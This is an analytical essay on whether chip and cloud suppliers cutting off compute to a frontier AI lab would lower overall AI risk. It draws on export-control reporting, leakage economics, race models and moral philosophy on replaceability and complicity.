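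The fall in price is weaker evidence than the offers. Prices were already falling in October, before the rule, and Jain's measurements ended little more than a week after the rule became public. SpaceX was reportedly cutting its prices at about the same time. The index also comes from a single start-up with an interest in publicising the market. Even after the fall, a B300 cost 58% more to rent than the $4.55 Jain gave for a year earlier, so the market was hardly flooded.

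Jain would not name the sellers or the buyers, and Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* found no confirmed buyers for the surplus. The reports do show suppliers trying to find other buyers within about a week. Whether they succeed will depend partly on where the chips are. The rule lets an American company rent capacity in Malaysia, so an operator there could replace a Chinese tenant without moving its machines. But customers may be harder to find elsewhere. Before the rule, one Singapore-based group told the Financial Times that it was "difficult to find enough non-Chinese clients outside the US", and data centres that can't fill their space may cut back.

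In January 2026, when the bureau began to review some sales to China case by case, including sales of Nvidia's H200, exporters had to certify that the sales would not delay American orders or divert manufacturing capacity from them, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. The government was worried that making chips for China would leave less factory time for American customers. Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China by 20 November, Kasanmascheff reported, and if it makes fewer of them, TSMC should be able to use the factory time for other chips.

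This outcome suited the government, which wanted less computing power in Chinese hands and does not object to American companies having more. A cloud company or chip designer that withheld chips because it feared reckless AI development would have less reason to welcome it, since the American buyers most eager for spare B300s probably include the other frontier labs.

### What denial has done to Chinese developers

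Chinese developers have paid much more for chips, waited longer for them and used worse ones. Tom's Hardware, in an article on Nvidia's rental limits, cited a Financial Times report that a rack of B300s sold for $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* gave a much lower figure, reporting that some Nvidia servers had doubled in price to nearly $1 million, and attributed the rise to a crackdown on smuggling.

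Such price gaps help to isolate the effect of withholding chips. The worldwide chip shortage raises prices inside and outside China, so it can't easily explain why the same rack costs almost five times as much inside. The gap reflects the small number of smuggled chips and the risks that smugglers take. It doesn't show what the average Chinese developer pays, because most have used other sources.

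Chinese companies have obtained computing power by renting capacity abroad. They have also bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards this year, although these are mostly useful for simpler work. They have ordered more than 6 million of a newer card that complies with the export rules, at least twice what Nvidia could reportedly make in 2027. Chinese chip designers are a growing source of chips. Huawei expects to supply about 1.6 million AI chips this year, Alibaba and Baidu about 1 million between them, and Cambricon 300,000. With other makers, the total could reach 3.5 million, but demand is well above 5 million.

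On those figures, Chinese-designed chips can meet at most 70% of demand. Their real contribution is probably smaller, because weak and strong chips are counted equally. CNA reported that China's leading labs still rely heavily on Nvidia's processors for their flagship models, particularly in early training, when a model needs the most compute.

Measuring how far the shortage has held back the models themselves is harder. The number of months by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones is an imperfect measure, because chips are only one cause of that gap. American labs have also had far more money. The gap is also smaller than the difference in chips would suggest, because Chinese labs can read published research and distil rivals' models, so a lab with few chips may come close to a model it could not have built by itself. Until November, Chinese labs were also renting large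 numbers of the chips they could not buy, so a gap measured before then shows at most the effect of a restriction they could partly avoid.

The November rule could be a better test, because it closes a route that Chinese labs relied on. Results will take a while, since data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain licences, and labs need months to train and release a new model. The labs are also looking for other routes. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had held talks about renting clusters of at least 8,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Europe, to serve users, not to train models. The rule applies in Europe too, so the deal would now need a licence if it exceeded the limit.

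Withholding chips also gives customers a reason to build up other suppliers. Semafor reported that some of China's biggest technology companies were scrambling for Huawei's chips after a new AI model suggested that the chips could perform at a very high level. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the United States should keep selling to China so that Chinese companies stay dependent on American technology. He has an obvious commercial interest in saying so, but the rush to Huawei fits his argument. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that Beijing has threatened countermeasures against the new rule.

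If Nvidia alone refused to supply an American lab, the lab could replace its chips more quickly than Chinese developers can. The export rules restrict chips by performance, regardless of who designs them, so a Chinese developer cannot get around them by turning to AMD or Google. Anthropic, for example, already has contracts with both companies and could use their chips instead of Nvidia's.

### Nvidia's power to approve customers

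Nvidia has already tried to influence who may rent its chips from other companies. In July 2026 it introduced the AI Compute Partnership, under which it promises to rent capacity in newly built data centres and guarantees their owners a minimum revenue. By late August it had committed $36 billion. According to the Wall Street Journal, the programme included Nvidia's reported demand that cloud companies lease only to customers it approved.

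This arrangement would solve a chip designer's main problem in reaching a lab. Nvidia usually doesn't know or control who rents a chip after it has sold it. A cloud company that depends on Nvidia's guarantee has a reason to accept Nvidia's conditions, and Nvidia could then withhold approval from a lab it thought reckless. This would work best on young neoclouds that need the guarantee to borrow money. Microsoft or Amazon could raise money without it and would be much less likely to let Nvidia choose their customers.

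According to the same report, Nvidia put some deals on hold because partners resented its attempts to influence their business and some people at Nvidia worried about antitrust scrutiny. Nvidia denied pausing the programme and said it "continues to evolve due to high demand". As Tom's Hardware pointed out, the denial concerns the whole programme, while the Journal had claimed only that Nvidia had held up some deals. Both statements could be true. The reported purpose of the approvals had no evident connection with AI safety.

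Nvidia had used similar controls to limit Chinese customers before the November rule. It more than halved the number of Asian buyers it authorised and required Southeast Asian providers that wanted to become official partners to install software that tracks its chips. Its staff also told cloud companies, by word of mouth, that at least 51% of their services had to go to customers from outside China, a requirement that applied only to new deals. Singh, in *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against serving Chinese firms*, describes this slightly differently, as a refusal to sell to anyone who rented more than half of their chips to Chinese companies.

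Nvidia's own limit let a cloud company do almost half its business with Chinese customers. A few weeks later, after the government's rule, sellers reportedly would not accept any Chinese business. The sellers and cloud companies were the same, and the main change was that the sellers themselves now faced legal risk. Nvidia's limit wasn't purely voluntary, since American lawmakers were pressuring the company when it introduced it.

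### Why a refusal by one chip company would be weaker

A government rule gives a supplier a legal reason to refuse a customer. Without one, Nvidia would have to justify the refusal on its own. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, but a dominant company has less freedom if its refusal shuts out competition. If Nvidia persuaded cloud companies not to serve a lab, it would face the same antitrust problem as cloud companies that agreed with each other to drop a customer. Nvidia has invested in Anthropic, so a rival lab could claim that Nvidia refused it to protect that investment.

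Shareholders would be a smaller legal obstacle, because American courts give directors wide latitude over which sales to make. Shareholders could still object to the lost revenue. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its Singapore subsidiary in 2025, 72% more than the year before, although this includes some sales to Taiwan and China. If Nvidia gives up a customer on its own, the revenue may go to a competitor, whereas a government restriction also binds competitors, and investors can't blame Nvidia's management for obeying the law.

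The four suppliers that rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic (SpaceX, Microsoft, Nscale and Lambda) account for up to $251 billion of its $895 billion in commitments, or about 28%. Nvidia's share of the chips Anthropic is using now is probably higher, because SpaceX's are already running and much of the rest has yet to arrive. Losing Nvidia's chips would hurt Anthropic badly for some months. But Google and Amazon own parts of the company and want it to use their chips, and AMD would presumably want the business.

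Those three designers could not make up the loss immediately, because they would need more processors from TSMC, which has many other orders to fill. Nvidia would meanwhile keep its share of TSMC's production capacity and sell the withheld chips to other customers. Unless Nvidia cut its orders to TSMC, its refusal would change which labs got chips but not the total number.

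## Would withdrawing compute from one lab lower the total risk?

Withdrawing compute from one lab would probably not lower the total risk by much if one supplier acts alone and then rents the chips to someone else. The lab loses compute until it finds a replacement, but other developers may gain as much as it loses. The change in total risk depends on how long the lab is short of compute, who gets its chips, and how much more dangerous its work is than theirs.

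A small model shows how these three things combine. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and no study has tested it.

### What the lab loses

Suppose a supplier provides a share *s* of a lab's compute and then leaves. In each later month *m*, the lab has still not replaced a fraction *g<sub>m</sub>* of what it lost. Its total loss *D*, in months of its usual compute, is

*D = s × (g<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub> + g<sub>3</sub> + …)*

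Suppose a supplier that provides 30% of a lab's compute, close to the rough estimate for Google's share at Anthropic, cuts the lab off. In a slack market, the lab replaces a third of the missing chips almost at once and the rest over the next few months. Its compute is 20 percentage points below its usual level in the first month, then 15, 10 and 5 points below in the next three, for a total loss of half a month of compute. In a shortage, the lab finds no replacements for a year and loses 3.6 months of compute.

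If the lab spreads the loss evenly, its training falls 3.6 months behind during the shortage, but it could protect its training by turning users away.

### What other developers gain

Assume for now that every developer adds risk in proportion to the compute it uses. Let *r* be the lab's risk per unit of compute, *q* the other developers' risk per unit, and *u* the fraction of the lab's lost compute that they gain. The reduction in total risk is

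*D × (r − u × q)*

Withdrawing compute from one lab lowers total risk only if that lab's risk per unit of compute exceeds *u* times that of the other labs, where *u* is the share of the freed compute that the others take up. If they take all of it (*u* = 1) and are 80% as risky per unit of compute, the reduction is a fifth of what it would be if the chips went unused.

The fraction *u* counts only net gains, so it excludes a customer that swaps suppliers with the lab. It depends largely on the state of the market. In a shortage, other labs are waiting for chips and will take nearly all the withdrawn compute. In a glut, they could already have rented as many idle chips as they wanted, so the withdrawn chips make little difference to them.

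The table shows how much total risk falls in each of the two markets, and when a supplier leaves the chips idle during a shortage. One unit is the risk the lab creates with one month of its usual compute.

| Case | Lab's loss, in months of compute | Others are 80% as risky | Others are equally risky | Others are 20% riskier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glut, others gain nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
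| Shortage, others take every chip | 3.6 | 0.72 | 0 | Risk rises by 0.72 |
| Shortage, supplier leaves the chips idle | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The lab loses about seven times as much compute in the shortage as in the glut, but if its rivals are 80% as risky as it is, total risk falls only 1.4 times as much. If they are more than about 86% as risky, the cut-off reduces total risk more in the glut, even though the lab loses little compute. In the shortage, the supplier also needs to know whether the lab is more or less dangerous than its rivals, since a misjudgement of 20% is enough to turn a gain into a loss. A cloud company that can't see its customers' code or data is poorly placed to judge this.

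It is hard to tell which of the two markets a supplier would have faced at the end of 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of chips, but *周末鬼故事多一則？*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reported that several price indices had stayed fairly stable.

### Leakage in oil and carbon markets

Climate economists call the same problem leakage. One country or company cuts its emissions, and others increase theirs in response. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives an extreme hypothetical case in which a Dutch carbon price on power generation cuts domestic emissions by one tonne. The Netherlands then imports more electricity, which raises emissions in other countries by one tonne, so total emissions don't change.

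According to the Ecofiscal Commission's *Arguments for and against "supply-side" climate policies*, the loss from leakage depends on how much of the forgone production others replace and how polluting their production is. The first corresponds to *u* and the second to the other labs' relative risk.

Leakage is usually partial. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, studied the retirement of highly polluting fossil-fuel assets. Allowing for leakage and for differences in pollution between producers, they found emissions reductions of around 40 to 50% for each barrel withheld. *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* uses company data on 84 reforms of oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019 to simulate a worldwide surcharge on producers. If only the OECD countries, most of them rich, adopted it, producers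 elsewhere would offset 47 to 73% of the reduction, leaving roughly a quarter to a half of the benefit.

Leakage is probably higher than this when a supplier drops a single lab. In the oil studies, the producer leaves the oil in the ground. A cloud company that drops a lab still has the chips and loses money while they stand idle, so it has a reason to rent them to someone else. This is more like an oil company refusing one customer and selling the same barrels to another, which hardly changes how much oil the world burns. The oil figures are a better guide to a supplier that keeps the freed chips off the market or orders fewer new ones. Even then, higher rents would give other suppliers a reason to build more.

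*Partners, Not Rivals*, from the American research institute Resources for the Future, explains how governments could avoid leakage when they restrict oil. Cutting supply raises the price and encourages production elsewhere, while cutting demand lowers the price and encourages consumption elsewhere. If a government cuts both by the same number of barrels, the effects on the price cancel out. A supplier that took chips off the market could likewise avoid leakage if other labs' demand for compute fell at the same time, for example because of a training limit that applied to all of them.

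### When one lab slows and the others do not

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models what other labs do when one of them holds back. Three labs race through a "takeoff period" that begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% probability of a catastrophe, such as a loss of control over AI. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and does not claim that they are accurate.

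Each lab chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable. It benefits from arriving early, including through better odds of leading the market, but it considers only what it stands to lose itself from a danger that all three labs share. In this calibration, all three spend 50%. Gan then holds one lab to a lower share and works out how the other two respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | The other two labs' share | Catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability if all three adopt the lower share |
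|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

Restraining one lab achieves only 27 to 30% of the reduction in risk that the same rule achieves when it binds all three. Most of the effect comes from the restrained lab itself, which accounts for a third of the risk. If it almost stopped and the other two carried on at 50%, the probability would fall to about 61%, so their slowing down accounts for only the last four percentage points of the drop.

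The other labs might not slow down. In Gan's model, small changes by one lab make its rivals slow down if the prize for leading the market is more than three times what each lab would be worth without it. If the prize is smaller, they speed up. In Gan's main case, the prize is exactly three times that value.

A typical withdrawal would achieve less than these results suggest. Gan's restrained lab keeps its chips and uses them to serve customers, so its rivals gain no compute. A cloud company that took the chips away could rent them to the other two labs.

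Driving a lab out of the race could lower the risk more. With two labs instead of three, Gan's model gives a research share of 11% and a catastrophe probability of 53%. Each lab then has one fewer rival to beat and takes half of the danger into account instead of a third. But in this calculation the departing lab's compute disappears. If the two remaining labs divided it between them, they would progress faster than in Gan's model.

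A lab that has just lost chips may also become less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half. The unsafe choice paid more immediately but made a setback at the end more likely if the player won or tied. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often.

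This evidence is weak. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make players more cautious, but the data did not support this. They found the effect of falling behind only when they explored the data afterwards. It was barely significant in one analysis (*p* = 0.048) and not significant in another (*p* = 0.113), and it appeared to reverse among players who had just chosen the unsafe option. A more consistent result was that players became more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. If real labs behaved the same way, a rival that used its new chips to hurry could encourage the rest to hurry too.

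### Risk is not proportional to compute

The simple model's least realistic assumption is that every month of compute is equally dangerous. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that progress grows with the square root of research compute, so a lab that halves its research compute still progresses at 71% of its former pace. On that assumption, a lab that lost 30% of its compute for a year would lose about two months of progress, not 3.6. In the glut it would lose about a week.

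With square-root returns, moving chips between labs of different sizes can also change the labs' combined progress. Suppose a large lab has 40 units of compute and a small one has 10. If a supplier takes 12 units from the large lab and the small lab rents them, the large lab's progress slows by 16%, the small lab's speeds up by 48%, and their combined progress rises by about 5%. If the supplier instead takes 3 units from the small lab and the large one rents them, combined progress falls by about 3%.

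If most of the danger comes from the most capable model, the leader's progress may matter more than the field's combined progress. Slowing the leader would then delay the danger, at least until someone catches up, and it may also slow the others. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind. In this model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because there would be less and less left to copy. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Taking chips from the leading lab could therefore slow the whole field, but passing them to its closest rival would help that rival catch up quickly.

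The danger also depends on when the lab loses the chips. Gan places three-quarters of the danger in the last three months of the 18-month period, when AI is most capable. In the two-country model, two rules slow the leader late in the period while the follower keeps racing. One raises the probability of a catastrophe from 80% to 87%, and the other raises it to 97%. The follower catches up just as both countries reach the most dangerous stage. Suppliers are also likely to act late, because they usually learn of a problem only after a model has shown what it can do.

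Lost demand may also mean fewer chips in later years. In the oil study, higher taxes mainly reduced exploration and new discoveries, with less effect on existing production. If a lab's chips stood idle after a cut-off and rents fell, cloud companies might similarly order fewer new ones. In a glut, when a cut-off has the smallest immediate effect, this would add a longer-term reduction in the supply of chips. In a shortage, other customers would take the chips, so cloud companies would have no reason to order fewer. The lab might even add to demand by ordering its own machines so that no cloud company could cut it off again.

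Less compute for everyone would not necessarily be safer either. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model labs that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. For each lab,

*p = B × X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>* and *s = A × X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × p<sup>−θ</sup>*

Here *X<sub>p</sub>* and *X<sub>s</sub>* are the compute spent on performance and safety, *p* is performance, and *s* is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is at each task. The exponents *β* and *α* give the returns to extra compute, and *θ* measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises. Jensen and colleagues found that, when the labs are alike, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if *θ* is greater than *α/β*.

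Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, a lab has an 80% chance of avoiding a disaster, and a higher compute price makes it halve its spending on both safety and performance. If *θ* is 2, safety becomes much harder with every gain in performance, so the weaker model is easier to control and the chance rises to about 85%. If *θ* is 0.5, the lost safety spending matters more and the chance falls to about 77%. The result depends on how safety improves with compute. Jensen and colleagues said researchers had studied this far less than how performance improves with compute.

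### When withdrawal would help

A withdrawal does the most good if the chips stay idle, but idling 50,000 chips that would rent for $5 an hour each would cost the supplier about $2.2 billion a year in lost income. The supplier could instead rent them out for something safer than frontier training, such as weather forecasting, but this would limit the compute available to frontier labs only if the customer would not otherwise have rented chips. If a weather service moved from another cloud, a frontier lab could take the chips it left behind. This would be the same kind of indirect leakage that the Dutch carbon price created.

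Joint action by suppliers halved activity on the Kiwi Farms forum. Similar action against an AI lab would make it harder for the lab to replace its chips, but the suppliers could still rent those chips to its rivals. To prevent this, they would have to apply the same safety conditions to every lab. In Gan's three-lab model, a rule that binds every lab achieves more than three times as much as one lab's restraint.

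The effect on risk also depends on how the lab uses the delay. In Gan's two-country model, the leader pauses its capability research for 12 months while the follower races. The probability of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29% if the leader moves the freed compute into safety research, but only to 71% if it gives the compute to customers. Most of this benefit depends on the assumption that only one country has to complete the dangerous period before the danger ends. If both have to, the probability is 99% with no pause, 96% if the compute goes to customers and 94% if it goes to safety research.

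A lab that loses its chips has less compute for safety research than one that pauses and keeps them. Under pressure, it might cut safety research first to protect its training run. Gan's calculations don't capture this effect because they assume that safety learning doesn't depend on the lab's total compute. If safety research continued at its normal rate, a two-month delay would lower the danger at every later stage by about 16%. If the lab learned nothing about safety, the delay would only prolong people's exposure to its existing models.

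The most promising use of withdrawal may be as a threat. If the lab changes its conduct to avoid a cut-off, no chips move and nobody else gains any. Suppose a lab could gain a month on its rivals by skipping a safety test, and its supplier has said that it will leave if the lab does so. The lab does better to run the test if

*chance of a cut-off × months lost > months gained*

In the shortage, being cut off would set the lab back 3.6 months, so a 28% chance of being caught and cut off is enough to deter it. In the glut, the lab would lose half a month, so even a guaranteed cut-off would not deter it.

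A shortage also makes the threat easier to believe, because the supplier can quickly find another customer for the chips. The lab will know that its rivals would get them, which gives it another reason to comply. The threat of withdrawal is therefore strongest during a shortage, when an actual withdrawal would do almost nothing to reduce total risk.

Deterrence still leaves a lot of risk. In Gan's example of a treaty between two countries, a 32% chance of discovering a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. If one country cheated anyway, it would have a 68% chance of succeeding. A supplier would also have to notice that a lab had skipped a test, which the supplier's usage records would not show.

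### Cutting off the more careful lab

Withdrawing compute from a lab raises total risk if its chips go to less safe labs. In the shortage, if the other labs take every chip and create 25% more risk per unit of compute, total risk rises by as much as the lab that lost the chips would have created in 0.9 months with its usual compute.

Anthropic makes a similar argument about pausing voluntarily. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models. The old policy committed Anthropic to keeping those risks at an acceptable level whatever other labs did. The new one describes this as a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moved, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research.

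Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, which gives it a reason to keep building. The argument also assumes that Anthropic is substantially more careful than its competitors, which they would dispute. If the assumption is true, though, the argument is stronger against a withdrawal than against a pause, because a lab that pauses keeps its chips and can use them for safety research, while a lab that is cut off may lose them to the competitors it was worried about.

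Jensen and colleagues' model suggests that favouring the more careful lab can raise the total risk. They call a lab more safety-conscious if it believes that safety is harder to achieve. Cheaper compute for a much more safety-conscious lab usually lowered the risk, but cheaper compute for a slightly more safety-conscious one often raised it. The model suggests one reason, which is that labs with similar abilities race harder and cut corners, so narrowing the gap between labs can raise the risk. A withdrawal that sends one lab's chips to the others works somewhat like a subsidy for the others. By analogy, it would reliably help only if the lab were much more careless than the others, and it would be riskiest if it reduced a clear leader to the level of its rivals.

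Suppliers may also cut off the wrong lab, because a lab that tests its models thoroughly and publishes the results gives its supplier more evidence of risk than a lab that does neither. Contract terms could make this worse. If a cloud company could leave whenever a lab abandoned its published safety policy, a lab with a strict policy could be cut off for breaching it, while a lab with a vague policy, or none, would be safe. A supplier could avoid penalising openness by requiring the same tests and disclosures from every lab it serves, and treating a refusal to disclose as a breach.

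## If others would supply the lab anyway, does a supplier still have reason to stop?

A supplier has less reason to leave a lab that would soon get the same compute elsewhere, but it may still have some. The usual defence for staying, the replaceability argument, runs as follows:

1. Supplying the lab is wrong only if the outcome is worse than it would be if the supplier stopped.
2. If the supplier stopped, the lab would get the same compute from someone else, just as soon.
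3. So supplying the lab makes the outcome no worse, and is not wrong.

If a supplier has reason to stop only when stopping would change the outcome, and others would fully replace what it supplies, then it has no reason to stop. Critics dispute the first premise because they think taking part in a wrong matters in itself, or the second because replacement is seldom certain or complete.

### Glover on weapons work and arms sales

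The British philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this argument in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (Glover, 2003, in Polish translation). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job improving chemical weapons because someone else would take it if he refused. Another is the similar defence people offered for British arms sales to South Africa. Glover pointed out that the same reasoning would excuse a hired killer, but he thought it very hard for anyone who judges acts by their consequences to refute.

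Glover first dealt with a weaker claim, that one person's act makes only a small difference. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. The next week, feeling guilty, each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate. No villager could notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit thinks he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that someone who contributes a hundredth of a noticeable harm has done a hundredth of that harm. Under this "principle of divisibility", a neocloud that supplies 2% of a reckless lab's compute can't excuse itself by pointing to its small share.

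The principle doesn't help when another company would take over a supplier's entire share. People often reply by asking what would happen if everyone acted that way. Glover, drawing on the philosopher David Lyons, thought this question added nothing once one described the act fully. Here, the full description is that the supplier is serving a lab that a competitor would otherwise serve. If every company did only that, no lab would get compute it would not have had anyway.

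Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who turns down the weapons job can do useful research instead, which the other applicants might never have done. He may influence his colleagues, and he can criticise weapons research without looking like a hypocrite. Likewise, a cloud company that leaves a lab can look for a customer that does more useful work, and people may take its calls for regulation more seriously than if it were earning billions from the lab.

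Glover called self-reinforcing side effects "spirals". When people lose confidence in a currency and stop buying it, its value falls, which puts off other buyers. One supplier's departure might similarly unsettle a lab's lenders and other suppliers. DDoS-Guard dropped Kiwi Farms two days after Cloudflare did, but both companies were under the same public pressure, so Cloudflare's example may have mattered little. A departure could also give the remaining suppliers a better reason to stay, because they could charge the lab more.

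Glover accepted the replaceability argument where the side effects are too weak to count against it. He rejected what he called the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's idea that lies may rule the world, but not through him, because one person's refusal to take part may harm others. He also thought it sometimes better not to publicise cases where the argument succeeds. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of class notes on Glover's essay, explains the worry that people would use bad versions of the argument to excuse terrible behaviour. A supplier with a $100 billion contract has an unusually strong incentive to use the argument this way.

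### Two suppliers, neither of them necessary

Suppose that cloud companies A and B both serve a lab, and that either could provide all the compute for a dangerous training run.

| | B keeps supplying | B stops |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps supplying** | The run goes ahead | The run goes ahead |
| **A stops** | The run goes ahead | The lab can't do the run |

Each company can truthfully claim that its own service makes no difference as long as the other keeps supplying the lab. *Reasons and Persons*, by the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), discusses a similar case in which two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shot leaves the victim worse off, given the other, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither shooter acted wrongly. Parfit proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if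 the act harms nobody by itself. On this view, both companies act wrongly.

Parfit limited the set to the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Without this limit, any bystander would count. The test is harder to apply to a lab that has three suppliers and needs two of them. Any two could stop the run by leaving, so there is no single smallest group.

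Parfit later withdrew this proposal. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he argued that each person need only consider the likely effects of his own act. If stopping costs A nothing, A can't make matters worse by stopping and will prevent the run if B stops too. A should therefore stop if there is "the slightest chance" that B will. But if stopping is costly and A stops alone, A loses its contract and achieves nothing, which is worse than if both had stayed. Each company then needs to know what the other will do, and real suppliers are nearly always in this position.

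Parfit also argued in the book that a person who has done the best he could alone may still have fallen short if he could have persuaded a group to do better. By that standard, a supplier that can't stop a lab by itself should try to get the other suppliers to join it. It could ask the government for a rule that binds them all, which would avoid the antitrust risk of a private agreement.

### When replacement is uncertain

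The second premise of the replaceability argument holds only if the lab would recover all its compute without delay. Parfit imagined a crowd of helpers who each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. Each pint gives the men more to drink until the cart is full. After that, another pint only makes it overflow, so a latecomer has no reason to add one. Similarly, a supplier's chips make no difference if the lab already has, or can readily get, all the compute it wants. Anthropic was short of compute for most of 2026, so each supplier's chips probably added to what it could do.

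Even if other suppliers would probably replace the one that stops, the small chance that they won't may matter a great deal. Parfit thought it might be reasonable to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not for a nuclear engineer to ignore the same chance of killing a million. He recommended multiplying the size of each possible effect by its probability.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a lab can't fully replace a departing supplier's chips. Suppose also that the resulting delay would lower the probability of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people by 0.1 percentage points. Leaving would then save 0.1 × 0.001 × 10,000,000 = 1,000 lives in expectation. If leaving costs the supplier $2 billion, that is $2 million per life. These numbers are invented, but they show how leaving could be worthwhile even if it would probably achieve nothing.

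But small chances of harm count too. If stopping were as likely to raise the risk, by freeing chips for a more reckless lab, as to lower it by the same amount, the harm would cancel the benefit.

Shrader-Frechette (1987) agreed with Parfit that people should not ignore tiny harms to large numbers of others but found his arguments "highly questionable", including his claim that a pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. That dispute matters less here, because a supplier contributes to the probability of a disaster. Parfit observed that one can plausibly deny that an unnoticeable benefit is a benefit, but not that a very small chance is a chance.

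### Complicity, and the supplier that believes its lab is the safest

Other philosophers reject the first premise, because a supplier may be wrong to take part in a harm that it could not have prevented. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) describe complicity as a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong, including contributions that are only potentially causal. If four marksmen shoot a victim and any one bullet would kill him, no single marksman is needed, but each would have been needed if the other rifles had jammed. A replaceable supplier is in the same position, since its chips would have been essential if its competitors had refused or run short.

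A contributor can be to blame for knowingly contributing to a wrong, even if it doesn't share the wrongdoer's aims. How much blame it deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible it is for contributing, how much it contributes, and how far it shares the wrongdoer's purpose. On this account, if Anthropic did something seriously wrong, Amazon would deserve more blame than a utility that sold Anthropic electricity, because Amazon owns part of the company and profits from its growth. Being replaceable can reduce only one of these factors, the size of the supplier's contribution.

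A supplier is also complicit only if its customer does something wrong. Parler's users had already posted threats when Amazon stopped hosting it. A lab that trains a risky model may not have harmed anyone yet, so a critic of its supplier has to argue that exposing people to the risk is itself wrong. If the lab has taken reasonable care, the supplier is not complicit in any wrong.

A cloud company might accept that every frontier lab takes unacceptable risks but honestly believe that its own customer takes the smallest. Lepora and Goodin allow it a defence, because they think contributing to a wrong can be right if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Glover discussed a harsher example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a traveller finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The soldiers offer to free the others if he shoots one. Williams thought it was not obvious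 that the traveller should accept, while Glover thought that refusing for the sake of one's integrity gave integrity too much weight.

The argument that a supplier should stay to keep the safest lab in the race conflicts with the argument that others would supply the lab anyway. If the lab could easily get the same chips elsewhere, the supplier could leave without handing the lead to a worse lab. The case for staying is stronger in a shortage, but the supplier then also has more power to demand changes from the lab.

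A supplier's honest belief that its customer is the safest lab may not be enough either. On the view Parfit set out in 1988, an unreasonable belief can't justify an act, however sincere it is. A cloud company can't see how its customer or rival labs test their models, and it has a financial reason to believe its customer is the safest. It would need evidence that an outsider with no money at stake would accept, such as independent tests of several labs.

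### Principle 19 and unlikely catastrophes

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights offer a supplier more practical guidance. The commentary to Principle 19 lists what a company should weigh when it is linked to a partner's abuse and can't change the partner's conduct.

The company should consider how severe the abuse is. Under the *UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (Shift's online edition), severity depends on scale, scope and "irremediable character", or roughly how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether it can be remedied. An AI catastrophe would rank near the top on all three. Under the commentary, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before it decides whether to end the relationship.

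A supplier should also consider whether the relationship is crucial. The commentary calls a relationship crucial if it provides a product or service that is essential to the company's business and has no reasonable alternative source. That describes a company's suppliers better than its customers. Amazon does resell Claude, but it could sell other models and rent its chips to other tenants, so it would struggle to call Anthropic crucial by that definition. A neocloud that had borrowed against a single lab's contract might go bankrupt if it lost the contract, but it would be losing revenue rather than an essential product or service.

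The last factor is the harm to human rights that leaving would cause. A lab that lost chips would probably cut service to its users first, and some of them may rely on its models for important work. If the lab can easily replace the supplier, it can keep serving those users, which reduces both the harm and the benefit of leaving.

The Guiding Principles cover potential harms as well as actual ones, but the commentary fits best where a company can identify a particular abuse, such as forced labour in a factory. The three measures of severity don't include probability. By those measures alone, a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe would rank above an injury that is sure to happen to a few hundred people. Multiplying the size of a harm by its probability, as Parfit does, would correct this, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability that one lab will cause a disaster.

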